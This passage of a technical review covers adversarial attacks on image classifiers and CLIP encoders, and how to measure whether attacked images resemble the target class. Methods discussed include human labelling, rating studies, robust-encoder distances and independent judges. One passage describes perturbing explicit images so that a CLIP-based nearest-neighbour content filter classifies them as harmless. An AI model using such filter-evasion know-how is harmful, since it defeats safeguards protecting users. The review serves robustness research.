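and people still recognise some class in x'. Some of their altered MNIST digits are images of this kind. Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. The judges were reliable, and all of them gave the same label to 98 of 100 clean digits.

For digits to which people gave a new label, the next table shows how often each network agreed with that label. In the last column, the attack could change a pixel by any amount but had to change as few pixels as possible, about 26 on average.

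| Network | Every pixel within 0.3 | Every pixel within 0.4 | Few pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% | 58% |

The ordinary network agreed with people most often in every column. The figures for a budget of 0.3 come from only about 21 images, but the other two columns show the same pattern. The adversarially trained network had learned to keep its answer under any perturbation up to 0.3, and it did so even when the digit had become a different one. The network with a mathematical guarantee up to 0.4 gave the original label to 96% of the automatically generated images at that budget. Its accuracy was 63% when measured against what people saw.

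ABS classifies an image by comparing it with a generated picture of each digit. When an attack changes its answer, the image tends to look like something between two digits. Yet ABS missed most of the changes in the first two columns that made people see a new digit. Resemblance under attack therefore shows that people can see the changes that alter a network's answer, but not that the network also responds to the changes that alter what people see.

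Tramèr and colleagues then trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often about the changed digits, and even budgets below 0.1 led to less agreement than ordinary training. No single budget avoids the problem, because the smallest perturbation that changes the right answer differs from image to image. With a budget below that size, the network may still respond to larger changes that mean nothing to people, while a budget above it trains the network to ignore a real change of class.

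Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network can learn to ignore real changes and still do well on ordinary test digits because datasets contain overly robust features, which predict the label and survive large perturbations but don't define the class for people. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8. A perturbation of up to 0.4 can change which digit people see without changing that number much. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

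The same problem may already affect colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues point to two attempts to train CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes of 32/255. Tsipras and colleagues' attacks made one class look like another at that budget. Tramèr and colleagues also cite Sharif and colleagues, who found that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. In one example on larger images, a change of 16/255 makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes, so a network trained to ignore every change of that size would still have to call the picture a cat.

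## How can resemblance to the target class be measured?

The attacked network's score for the target class can't show whether an image resembles that class, though it is the easiest number to report for a targeted attack. PGD changes the image specifically to raise that score, so the score goes up whether the changes look like features of the target class, such as wheels, or only like speckle. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) mentions an early demonstration that a network can be highly confident about pictures that people can't recognise. Evidence of resemblance has to come from a person or from a model that the attack did not use.

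### Asking people

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a horse towards "truck". Researchers could judge the result in at least five ways:

| Measure | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free labelling | What is this? | Misses a resemblance too slight to change the label |
| Forced choice | Which of these two looks more like a truck? | Doesn't show whether either looks much like a truck |
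| Rating | How much does this look like a truck, from 1 to 5? | Depends on the other images in the session |
| Independent classifier | How far does another network's score for "truck" rise? | May respond to patterns that people can't see |
| Perceptual distance | Is the image now closer to photographs of trucks? | An attack can fool the distance too |

Free labelling is the strictest test, and *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* used it in its human study. If an image of a horse is perturbed so that a classifier labels it "truck", resemblance should be measured by how often people also answer "truck". A drop in "horse" answers is not enough, because the perturbation may only hide the horse, which *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) calls the masking effect.

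Extra answer options can capture partial resemblance. In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025), a study of objects and their lookalikes, people labeled each picture as a real member of a named class, a lookalike or something else. Five people judged each of 500 items and disagreed mostly about similar classes, such as dogs and wolves. With these options, people could report that a perturbed image of a horse looks somewhat like a truck without having to call it one.

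Forced choice can detect much weaker effects, but those effects may be fragile. Elsayed and colleagues showed people an image briefly and made them choose between two wrong classes. The bias towards the target class was significant for quick answers but not for slow ones.

The wording of the question also determines what a forced choice measures. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), people saw an attacked image next to its original and chose the attacked one as more realistic in 47% of trials, where 50% would mean the two looked equally real. This is good evidence that the attacked images looked natural, but an image of a horse altered to look like a real truck would also score about 50%. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) describes tests whose instructions specify which aspect of the images to compare. A test of target resemblance should likewise name the target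 class.

### Ratings and the SCOOTER design

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed procedure for rating studies and applied it to six attacks. These attacks alter colours or use a diffusion model to edit the picture, with no limit on pixel changes.

Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further items were attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more. In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited remained after this screening. The six experiments had 346 eligible participants in total.

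People noticed all six attacks. Even the subtlest one had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real images in the same experiment.

SCOOTER measures whether people notice that an image has been changed, not whether they see the target class. If an attack neatly redrew a 0 as an 8, people might still rate the image as real. But researchers could keep the procedure and ask about the target class instead, for example, "How much does this look like a truck?"

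Two of its lessons would still apply. The first is that ratings depend on the other images in the session. Real images averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments, but only 0.59 and 0.72 in the two where the attacked images were hardest to spot. If one group rated attacks on a capsule network and another rated attacks on a CNN, this effect could explain part of any difference in their ratings. Each participant should therefore see images from both networks.

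A study with too few participants may fail to find a difference that exists. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, which supports "no difference" only if the data rule out a gap larger than a margin fixed in advance, here 0.2 rating points. Anyone who claims that attacks on an ordinary network add no resemblance to the target class needs a test of this kind.

### Replacing people with models

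A SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215, while having the language model GPT-4o rate up to 2,966 images costs about $5. GPT-4o identified most of the attacked images for four of the six attacks. But it did worst on the subtlest attack, where a careful judge matters most. Its average rating for those images was +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's average was −0.52.

Standard formulas for image similarity did worse. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 of them with people's ratings of individual images. The highest correlation for any attack was 0.46, and for several attacks even the best formula's correlation was close to zero. These formulas also compare the attacked image with its original, so they don't measure resemblance to the target class. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that attacks at 8/255 changed images by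 an average of 0.067 on LPIPS, a popular measure. Cropping two pixels from the edge and resizing the image changed it by 0.074.

A more relevant distance would compare the attacked image with photographs of the target class. Encoders such as CLIP make this possible. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The distance between two images can then be

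d(x₁, x₂) = √(1 − cos(φ(x₁), φ(x₂)))

where φ(x) is the embedding of image x and cos is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. A cosine of 0.84 gives a distance of 0.4, and one of 0.96 gives 0.2.

An attacker can reduce this distance without changing what people see. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested a filter for sexually explicit pictures that gives each picture the class of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled images. They perturbed explicit pictures by up to 8/255, too little to make them look harmless, to bring their embeddings closer to those of 16 harmless pictures. With ordinary CLIP, the attack raised the share of explicit pictures whose nearest neighbour was harmless from 0.2% to 89%.

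Adversarial training makes the distance more reliable. Croce and colleagues used two methods to fine-tune CLIP on attacked images. TeCoA trains the encoder to match an attacked image to the name of its correct class, and FARE trains it to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean image. With the FARE encoder, the same attack succeeded for 18.6% of explicit pictures.

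The robust encoders also agreed more with people on unattacked images. In the NIGHTS dataset, people chose which of two pictures was more like a third. The next table shows how often each encoder's choice matched theirs, before and after an attack at 4/255. It also includes results for BAPPS, a similar dataset of small image patches.

| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
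|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

These results make a robust encoder a better measure of resemblance than an ordinary one, though the low figures on attacked BAPPS patches show that it can still fail badly. NIGHTS also measures similarity in features such as pose, colour and the number of objects, so an encoder that agrees with people there may not accurately measure how much a perturbed image of a horse looks like a truck.

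We can partly check what such a judge responds to by changing an image until its embedding matches that of a photograph. Croce and colleagues did this starting from a plain grey image. With ordinary CLIP the result was only noise, but with the FARE encoder it was a picture with recognisably the same content as the photograph. An encoder that matches noise to a photograph shouldn't be used to judge whether an attack has made an image look like the target class.

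### Measuring independent evidence for the target

Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, carried out the most careful test so far of whether a model's own score predicts what an independent judge finds. They separate five levels of evidence and stress that success at one level doesn't imply success at another:

| Level | What is at issue | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
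| L0 | Which class the attacker intended | A link from the target to a defined class, for example in WordNet |
| L1 | Whether the attacked model matches the image to the target | That model's own similarity score |
| L2 | Whether an independent model finds the target | Outside judges that have passed control tests |
| L3 | Whether the target affects later tasks | Captions, answers to questions or search results |
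| L4 | Whether people see the target | A human study planned in advance |

Their experiments cover L1 and L2. The main judge at L2 is a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If z_c is the judge's raw score for class c, its margin for the target a is

m_a(x) = z_a − log( mean over c ≠ a of exp(z_c) )

The attack changes this margin by D_a = m_a(x') − m_a(x). Yang and Zhou then subtract the average change for 16 other classes b, drawn at random from the judge's labels, and leave the image itself unchanged:

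S_a = D_a − average of D_b over the 16 shuffled targets

The subtraction matters because an attack can raise the target's margin just by hiding the source. Suppose the judge gives a picture a raw score of 20 for "horse" and 0 for every other class. The margin for "truck" is about −13.1. If the attack blurs the horse and its score drops to 10, the margin for "truck" rises to about −3.1, although nothing in the picture looks more like a truck. The margins for the 16 shuffled targets also rise by 10, so S_a is 0. If the attack also raises the score for "truck" from 0 to 5, S_a is about 5, and the judge's odds for "truck" over any class still at 0 rise by a factor of about 150.

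#### The reference level of 5.37

To decide how large S_a should be, Yang and Zhou blended source images with real photographs of the target class. In a 50% blend, a pixel that is 100 in the source and 180 in the target photograph becomes 140. The judge's evidence for the target rose steadily with the target photograph's share of the blend. It averaged 5.37 at 50%, and they fixed this value as the reference level before the main experiments.

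The level is somewhat uncertain, because the same blend averaged 5.71 on held-out images and 4.65 on another set. Nobody has asked people what they see in these blends. Gaziv and colleagues' blends didn't make people choose the target more often, but they went only about 23% of the way.

#### Six encoders under the same attack

Yang and Zhou attacked ordinary CLIP, four adversarially fine-tuned versions of it (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES), and SigLIP, an ordinary encoder from a related family. The attack took 20 steps to move the image's embedding towards the embedding of the target's name and away from that of the correct class.

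The main experiment compared CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, with 300 pairs of image and target for each encoder and budget. At 64/255, the target entered the judge's top five classes for 29.3% of the images made with TeCoA and 1.3% of those made with CLIP. Mean evidence was 5.24 for TeCoA and 0.79 for CLIP. A second experiment covered all six encoders:

| Encoder | Evidence at 4/255 | At 16/255 | At 64/255 | Target in top five at 64/255 | Encoder's own score at 64/255 |
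|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.0% | 0.49 |
| SigLIP | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.3% | 0.28 |
| FARE | 0.33 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 18.0% | 0.38 |
| TeCoA | 0.28 | 2.97 | 4.98 | 26.7% | 0.32 |
| PMG | 0.39 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 26.3% | 0.32 |
| TRADES | 0.37 | 2.87 | 4.30 | 21.3% | 0.32 |

At a budget of 4/255, there was almost no evidence of the target for any encoder. At the two larger budgets, all four robust encoders produced much more evidence than CLIP did, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

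No encoder's average reached 5.37. The nearest results were 5.24 and 4.98 for TeCoA in the two experiments and 4.90 for PMG. Yang and Zhou call these results inconclusive because all three would have passed with the repeat measurement of 4.65 as the reference level.

An average also does not show how much the images differ. For TeCoA at 64/255 in the main experiment, the standard deviation was 4.43. If the values followed a bell curve, almost half of these images would exceed 5.37, while many others would show little sign of the target. Under the same assumption, fewer than 1% of the images for CLIP would exceed 5.37.

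#### When the attacked model's score is informative

CLIP gave the images made by attacking it the highest scores in the table, but by the independent judge's measure they contained less evidence of the target class than images made with any robust encoder. A stronger attack didn't increase that evidence. On a separate set of images, 100 steps of PGD at 64/255 raised CLIP's own score from 0.49 to 0.63 but lowered the judge's from 0.75 to 0.61.

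Within the robust encoders, images with a larger gain in the encoder's own score tended to show more independent evidence of the target class, with rank correlations from 0.24 to 0.51. Within ordinary CLIP, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0. Even the highest correlation leaves most of the variation between images unexplained, so a robust encoder's score can help rank its own images but can't replace an independent measure of resemblance.

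Scores from different encoders aren't comparable. In the main experiment, the encoder with the higher average score always had less independent evidence. Yang and Zhou predicted the same pattern across all six encoders, but SigLIP had both the lowest score and the least evidence. The correlation between score and evidence across the six was 0.03.

#### What the judge leaves open

The study had no human judges, and its main judge is an ordinary network, so some of the evidence at L2 could come from non-robust features that people can't see. A second judge, a vision transformer, ranked the encoders similarly at the two larger budgets, but it was also trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way and could respond to the same features. A robust judge would reduce this problem but might miss real changes, as robust networks did with Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits.

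The encoders were released models rather than versions trained to differ only in robustness, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap. Yang and Zhou could not confirm FARE's training budget.

The top budget is also very large. Changing every value in a 224×224 image by 64/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 97, three times the budget at which Gaziv and colleagues changed what most people saw. The attack may not have used the full 64/255, because 20 steps of Yang and Zhou's chosen size would normally change a value by at most about 51/255. But attacks with 100 steps didn't reach the reference level either.

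### What a sound test would look like

A sound test would compare networks that differ in only one respect, such as adversarial training or the use of capsules. The attacks on each network would start from the same photographs, which every network classifies correctly, and use the same randomly chosen target classes.

A study needs to compare the networks both at equal perturbation budgets and at equal attack success rates. Suppose attacks succeed half the time with a budget of 1/255 on an ordinary network and 12/255 on a robust one. If people see the target class only in the robust network's images, the larger perturbation might be the only reason. Attacking the ordinary network at 12/255 would show whether it is, provided the attack continues after the network's prediction changes.

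Earlier studies show how to equalise attack success. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) describes raising the budget for each model until the attack affected them all equally. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) used two attacks that aimed for a target score of 0.99 on the same network, then studied the resulting images with 35 people.

People should label the results of all attempts, including those that failed or that a detector caught. For example, 1,000 attacks on a capsule network might turn out like this:

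| Outcome | Attempts | Labelled as the target by people |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the network and passed the detector | 300 | 210 |
| Fooled the network but failed the detector | 400 | 40 |
| Did not fool the network | 300 | 10 |

People chose the target class for 70% of the undetected images, 36% of all images that fooled the network, and 26% of all attempts. The 70% figure describes the defence as a whole, so the 36% figure is a better guide to what fools the classifier.

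The human labels need the same shuffled-target correction as Yang and Zhou's judge. If people label 12% of attacked 0s as 8 when the target was 8, and 9% when the target was another digit, only three percentage points are due to the target. The other nine would come from damage that happens to make a 0 look like an 8.

The labellers should not know the source, the target, the attack or the network. They should have unlimited time and be able to answer "none of these", and researchers could then ask them what else the picture resembles. Each session should mix attacked images from every network with clean photographs and blends of real source and target images at several strengths. The blends would show how much of a real truck an image must contain before people report one, and would also let researchers compare Yang and Zhou's reference level with human judgements.

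Smaller effects require more images to detect. A study needs about 290 images per network to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% target labels at the usual 5% significance level, even if every image is labeled without error. Detecting a bias of two percentage points, like the one Veerabadran and colleagues found at their smallest perturbation budget, would require thousands of images or a forced choice.

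## Does resemblance show that a model uses human features?

Qin and colleagues argue that networks should classify images "based on the same properties of the image that people use", and they took target resemblance as a sign that capsule networks come closer to doing so. One way to fill in the reasoning is this:

1. The network's answer depends only on features that people also use.
2. An attacker can therefore change the answer only by changing those features.
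3. A strong attack finds roughly the cheapest change that works.
4. A change big enough to make the network choose the target class is big enough for people to see the target's features.
5. The attacked image therefore resembles the target class.

Even in this direction, the argument needs more than shared features, because the fourth step assumes that people and the network are about equally sensitive to them. Suppose a network recognises zebras only by their stripes, but responds even to stripes that are only 2 brightness levels out of 255 darker than the surrounding coat. An attacker could add stripes too faint for people to see to an image of a horse, and the network would classify it as a zebra. The image would still look like a plain horse to people, even though the network uses a human feature.

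Qin and colleagues' argument depends on inferring from resemblance that a model uses human features. That inference is invalid because networks that rely on other features can also produce perturbations that resemble the target class.

### Resemblance from the wrong features

In a capsule network, the decoder or the detector might account for the resemblance. But even with a plain attack on a plain classifier, resemblance can be misleading evidence that the classifier uses human features.

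Suppose a network scores an image 10 points lower for "truck" than for "horse". Each unit of visible wheels added to the image closes the gap by 3 points, and each unit of a texture that means nothing to people closes it by 1. The attack with the smallest ℓ2 norm adds 3 units of wheels and 1 of texture, a change of length √10, or about 3.2. The result looks somewhat like a truck. But adding 10 units of texture and no wheels would also close the gap. The first attack therefore shows that adding wheels takes a smaller change than adding texture, but not whether wheels are the only way to change the network's answer.

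A network can also classify inputs without using the human feature at all. Tramèr and colleagues describe a toy problem in which people classify an input by its first number alone, which is +½ or −½. The second number is +1 or −1 and has little to do with the class in the real world. But datasets are cleaner than the real world, and in a dataset the second number might match the class 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second number then keeps about 95% accuracy under any perturbation up to 0.99, although a change of that size can flip the sign of the first number and so change the class people would give.

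An attacker has to shift the second number by more than 1 to fool this classifier. If that number represents something visible, such as how much of a digit is white, the attacked image gains a noticeable property of the target class. People asked which of two images looks more like the target might well choose the attacked image, even though the feature that defines the class for them hasn't changed.

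### When resemblance would be good evidence

Resemblance is evidence that a network uses human features to the extent that attacks on networks without such features rarely produce it. Suppose that attacks on networks with human features produce a clear resemblance 80% of the time. If attacks on other networks do so 60% of the time, one such image raises the probability that the network uses human features from 50% to only 57%. If they do so 5% of the time, the same image raises it from 50% to 94%.

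A small perturbation budget makes resemblance less common in models that don't use human features, and so does an attack that follows only the classification loss. Raw-score gradients are less useful here, since they can change while every prediction stays the same. Resemblance that persisted when the attacker tried to avoid it within the same budget would also help, since the attacker then probably couldn't change the prediction without making the image look like the target class.

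The resemblance should also hold across many images of a class. Dujmović and colleagues reason that if a network represents penguins as people do, any pattern it confidently classifies as a penguin should look about equally like one to people. In their experiments, how much people agreed with the network depended heavily on which pattern they saw, so a few convincing pictures can come from a network that represents the class quite differently from the way people do.

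### Three meanings of "the same features"

The claim that a network uses the same features as people could mean at least three things:

- The network and people rely on the same regions of the image, such as a monkey's face.
- A change to the image has the same causal effect on both, so that whatever moves the network's answer towards "truck" also moves people's.
- The network assigns to each class the same full set of images that people would.

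Sharing regions is the weakest of these, because two observers can both rely on the face while one uses the shape of the eyes and the other uses fine speckle in the fur. Sharing the full set is the strongest, because two observers who agree about every possible image also agree about every change that alters a label. Target resemblance is evidence about causal effect, but only for the changes that the attack made.

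Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, give a case that does well on causal effect and badly on the full set. They start with a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and change it step by step towards a photograph of another, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step they remove the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose". If the remaining difference is (3, 4) and the gradient lies along the first axis, they move along (0, 4). A small correction then keeps the confidence high. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 values, so removing one direction at each step hardly restricts the path.

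Balasubramanian and colleagues tried this with about 1,000 source photographs and five targets for each. One of the networks was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255, the kind of network on which ordinary attacks tend to produce images that resemble the target class. The final images differed from the target photographs by a root mean square of 0.029, about 7 steps out of 255. Along the straight line from each source to its final image, the network's confidence in the source class averaged 0.93. Judging by eye and with image-similarity formulas, the researchers describe the final images as almost indistinguishable from the targets, though some contain faint traces of the source.

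The final image can also be described as a terrier with a perturbation that makes the network classify it as a goose. The perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 11 for an image of 224×224 pixels, roughly a third of the budget at which Gaziv and colleagues changed what most people saw. Some individual pixel values changed by about three-quarters of their range, so these images don't contradict the network's robustness to changes of up to 4/255 per value. They show that an adversarially trained network can give the target's label to an image that hardly resembles the target, even though an ordinary attack on the same network would tend to make the image look like the target.

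### The set of images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues test the full set more directly. For each class c, they study every image to which a network gives a score above 0.9:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

They call this the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start from random noise, follow the gradient that raises the class's score, and stop once the score passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective dimension (the participation ratio) is

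(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Two directions with equal variance give 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

The effective dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, the effective dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but it stayed near 250 even for the most robust networks. The next table shows four of the networks. Salvatore and colleagues themselves judged which samples were recognisable.

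| Robust accuracy | Effective dimension | Classes with recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | None |
| 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60.04% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Horse, dog |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Horse, dog, deer |

Most other samples looked like noise. Robust networks typically give a score of only 60% to 70% to test photographs they classify correctly, so these networks gave the noise higher scores than they give most real photographs.

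The problem also occurs with larger images and with networks that aren't trained on fixed labels. For CLIP at full resolution, the effective dimension was over 135,000 out of 150,528, and a meaningless string of letters gave much the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

The difference between 3,060 and 10 would probably remain large even if we counted every image that people would call a cat, not only the photographs in a dataset. People also accept noisy photographs, and noise varies in every direction, but the participation ratio gives little weight to directions with little variance. If photographs of a class vary in ten directions with a variance of 20 each, adding plainly visible noise of about 25 steps per value raises their effective dimension only from 10 to about 13. Drawings and cartoons would raise it further, but probably not to anywhere near 3,000.

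The sampling method is a more serious limitation. Random noise already varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network needs only a slight push to classify noise as a cat, the samples stay close to where they started and keep most of that variation. The figure of 3,060 therefore mainly reflects how close the network's "cat" images are to arbitrary noise. Consistent with this, the squared ℓ2 distance from the noise to the sampled image was about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension and close to zero for those with the highest. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements from natural photographs, with "truck" as the class, and found that they closely tracked the distances from noise. This check measured only how far away the set is, so it doesn't show what dimension a sample started from photographs would have.

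### Recognisable attacks and unrecognisable samples

Attacks on a robust network can make an image look like a horse even if most of the images the network classifies as horses look like noise. A linear classifier shows how. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value by the matching value in a blurry picture of a horse, adds up the results and classifies the image as a horse if the sum passes a threshold. The gradient of the sum is the blurry picture, whatever the input, so an attack on a photograph of a truck makes the photograph look more like a horse. But the threshold restricts the image along only one direction out of 3,072. A noise image needs to contain only enough of the horse picture to reach the threshold, and a person might see only the noise.

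The same distinction applies to robust networks, though they are more complicated. Perturbing a natural photograph tests the network's responses near that photograph, where training has shaped them, while sampling from noise tests its responses in regions that training never covered.

When an attack stops may also matter. Salvatore and colleagues stopped as soon as the score passed 0.9, whereas many attacks keep adding features of the target until they run out of steps. This may partly explain why Gaziv and colleagues' attacks from noise usually led people to choose the target class. The two studies used different networks and datasets, so comparing them can't show whether the stopping point made the difference.

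### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Matching one class score barely constrains what an image looks like. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that should be easier for a human-like network to pass. Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart. To make a model metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations for a photograph at one stage, then adjusted a noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. In a network that only passes information forward, all later stages then match too, including the final classification.

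If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise every metamer as the same kind of object as the photograph. Groups of about 20 people saw metamers and photographs, each followed by a noise mask, and sorted them into 16 categories. The metamers came from ten networks, five of them trained on larger datasets than the rest. People recognised metamers from early stages well, but for the latest stages their accuracy fell close to chance (about 6%). Neither training without labels nor training on images altered to make networks rely less on texture solved the problem.

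Passing this test is only weak evidence that a model uses human-like features, although failing it is strong evidence that it doesn't. A network that copied its input would pass, because only the original photograph would produce the same output.

Other networks also had trouble recognising a network's metamers. The better they recognised them, the better people did too, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. Each person might also have such peculiarities, and Feather and colleagues can't rule this out because nobody can make metamers for a human brain. They argue that a recognition system doesn't have to have these peculiarities, since some changes to training and design greatly reduced them in networks.

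*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this account. Late-stage metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but images made to match several networks at once could look natural and recognisable. Matching several networks reduces the influence of any one network's quirks on the image.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) shows that the search method also matters. Its gradient-free method finds images that preserve a network's response. For late layers of standard networks, other networks classified these images far more accurately than they classified metamers, although the images were further from the original photographs. The unrecognisable metamers still exist, so the standard networks fail the test. But we can't use the share of recognisable images in one experiment to infer the share among all images that preserve the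 response.

### Do attacks fall where people look?

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks rely on the same regions as people. They used ClickMe, a collection of maps in which people marked the parts of an image that help them recognise the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. For 283 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they used untargeted PGD to look for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the network's answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between the perturbation and the human map. A high correlation means the attack made its largest changes to the parts people find most useful.

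More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (a correlation of 0.70 across networks), but those perturbations matched the human maps less well (−0.53). For the most accurate network, at 89.57% on ImageNet, the average correlation with the maps was −0.15, so the perturbations tended to fall on parts that people found less useful. For MixNet-L, at 78.98%, it was 0.38. Most networks whose perturbations matched the maps well could also be fooled by small perturbations. Such a network can match people fairly well on regions and still fail to match them on causal effect, because a faint change to a monkey's face may change the network's answer but not a person's.

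The maps record where people look but not what they see there. An attack that covered the face with meaningless speckle would score well. An attack that added wheels under a horse might make the picture look like a truck but score badly, because people had marked the horse's head. The test therefore measures something different from resemblance to the target class.

Linsley and colleagues also trained 14 networks with a "neural harmonizer", which penalises a network when its gradients differ from the ClickMe maps. Attacks on these networks matched the maps better than attacks on any other network tested. The test photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, so the networks had not simply memorised the maps for those photographs. But they had been trained to do almost exactly what the test measured. Showing the attacked images to people would test whether perturbations that match the maps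 also change what people see.

### What adversarial training improves

The best support for the inference is that resemblance tends to accompany a closer match with people. Adversarial training, which makes attacked images resemble the target class, also improves the results of both tests. Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained vision networks, and people recognised the metamers of all five better than those of standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect, and smoothing a standard network's metamers helped less. In Linsley and colleagues' study, adversarially trained networks were unusual in withstanding strong perturbations while keeping a moderate match with the human maps.

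The match is far from complete, though, and more robustness doesn't reliably improve it. People still found late-stage metamers of adversarially trained networks harder to recognise than photographs. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and metamer recognition correlated at 0.73, but mainly because the adversarially trained group scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of the network AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised one version's metamers much better than the other's. Linsley and colleagues report that attacks on adversarially trained networks changed the background at least as much as the object.

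On some tests, adversarial training makes the match with human perception worse. Balasubramanian and colleagues blended each source photograph with two final images that looked like other classes, in many proportions. Over these blends, confidence in the source class averaged 0.83 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the ordinary one, even though the ordinary network was more confident about the source photographs. The effects were less clear for a vision transformer.

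Tramèr and colleagues give a reason to expect this kind of problem with any simple limit on perturbation size. To avoid it, training would need a distance measure that always places an image closer to images of its own class than to images of another. They prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could correctly classify a new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.
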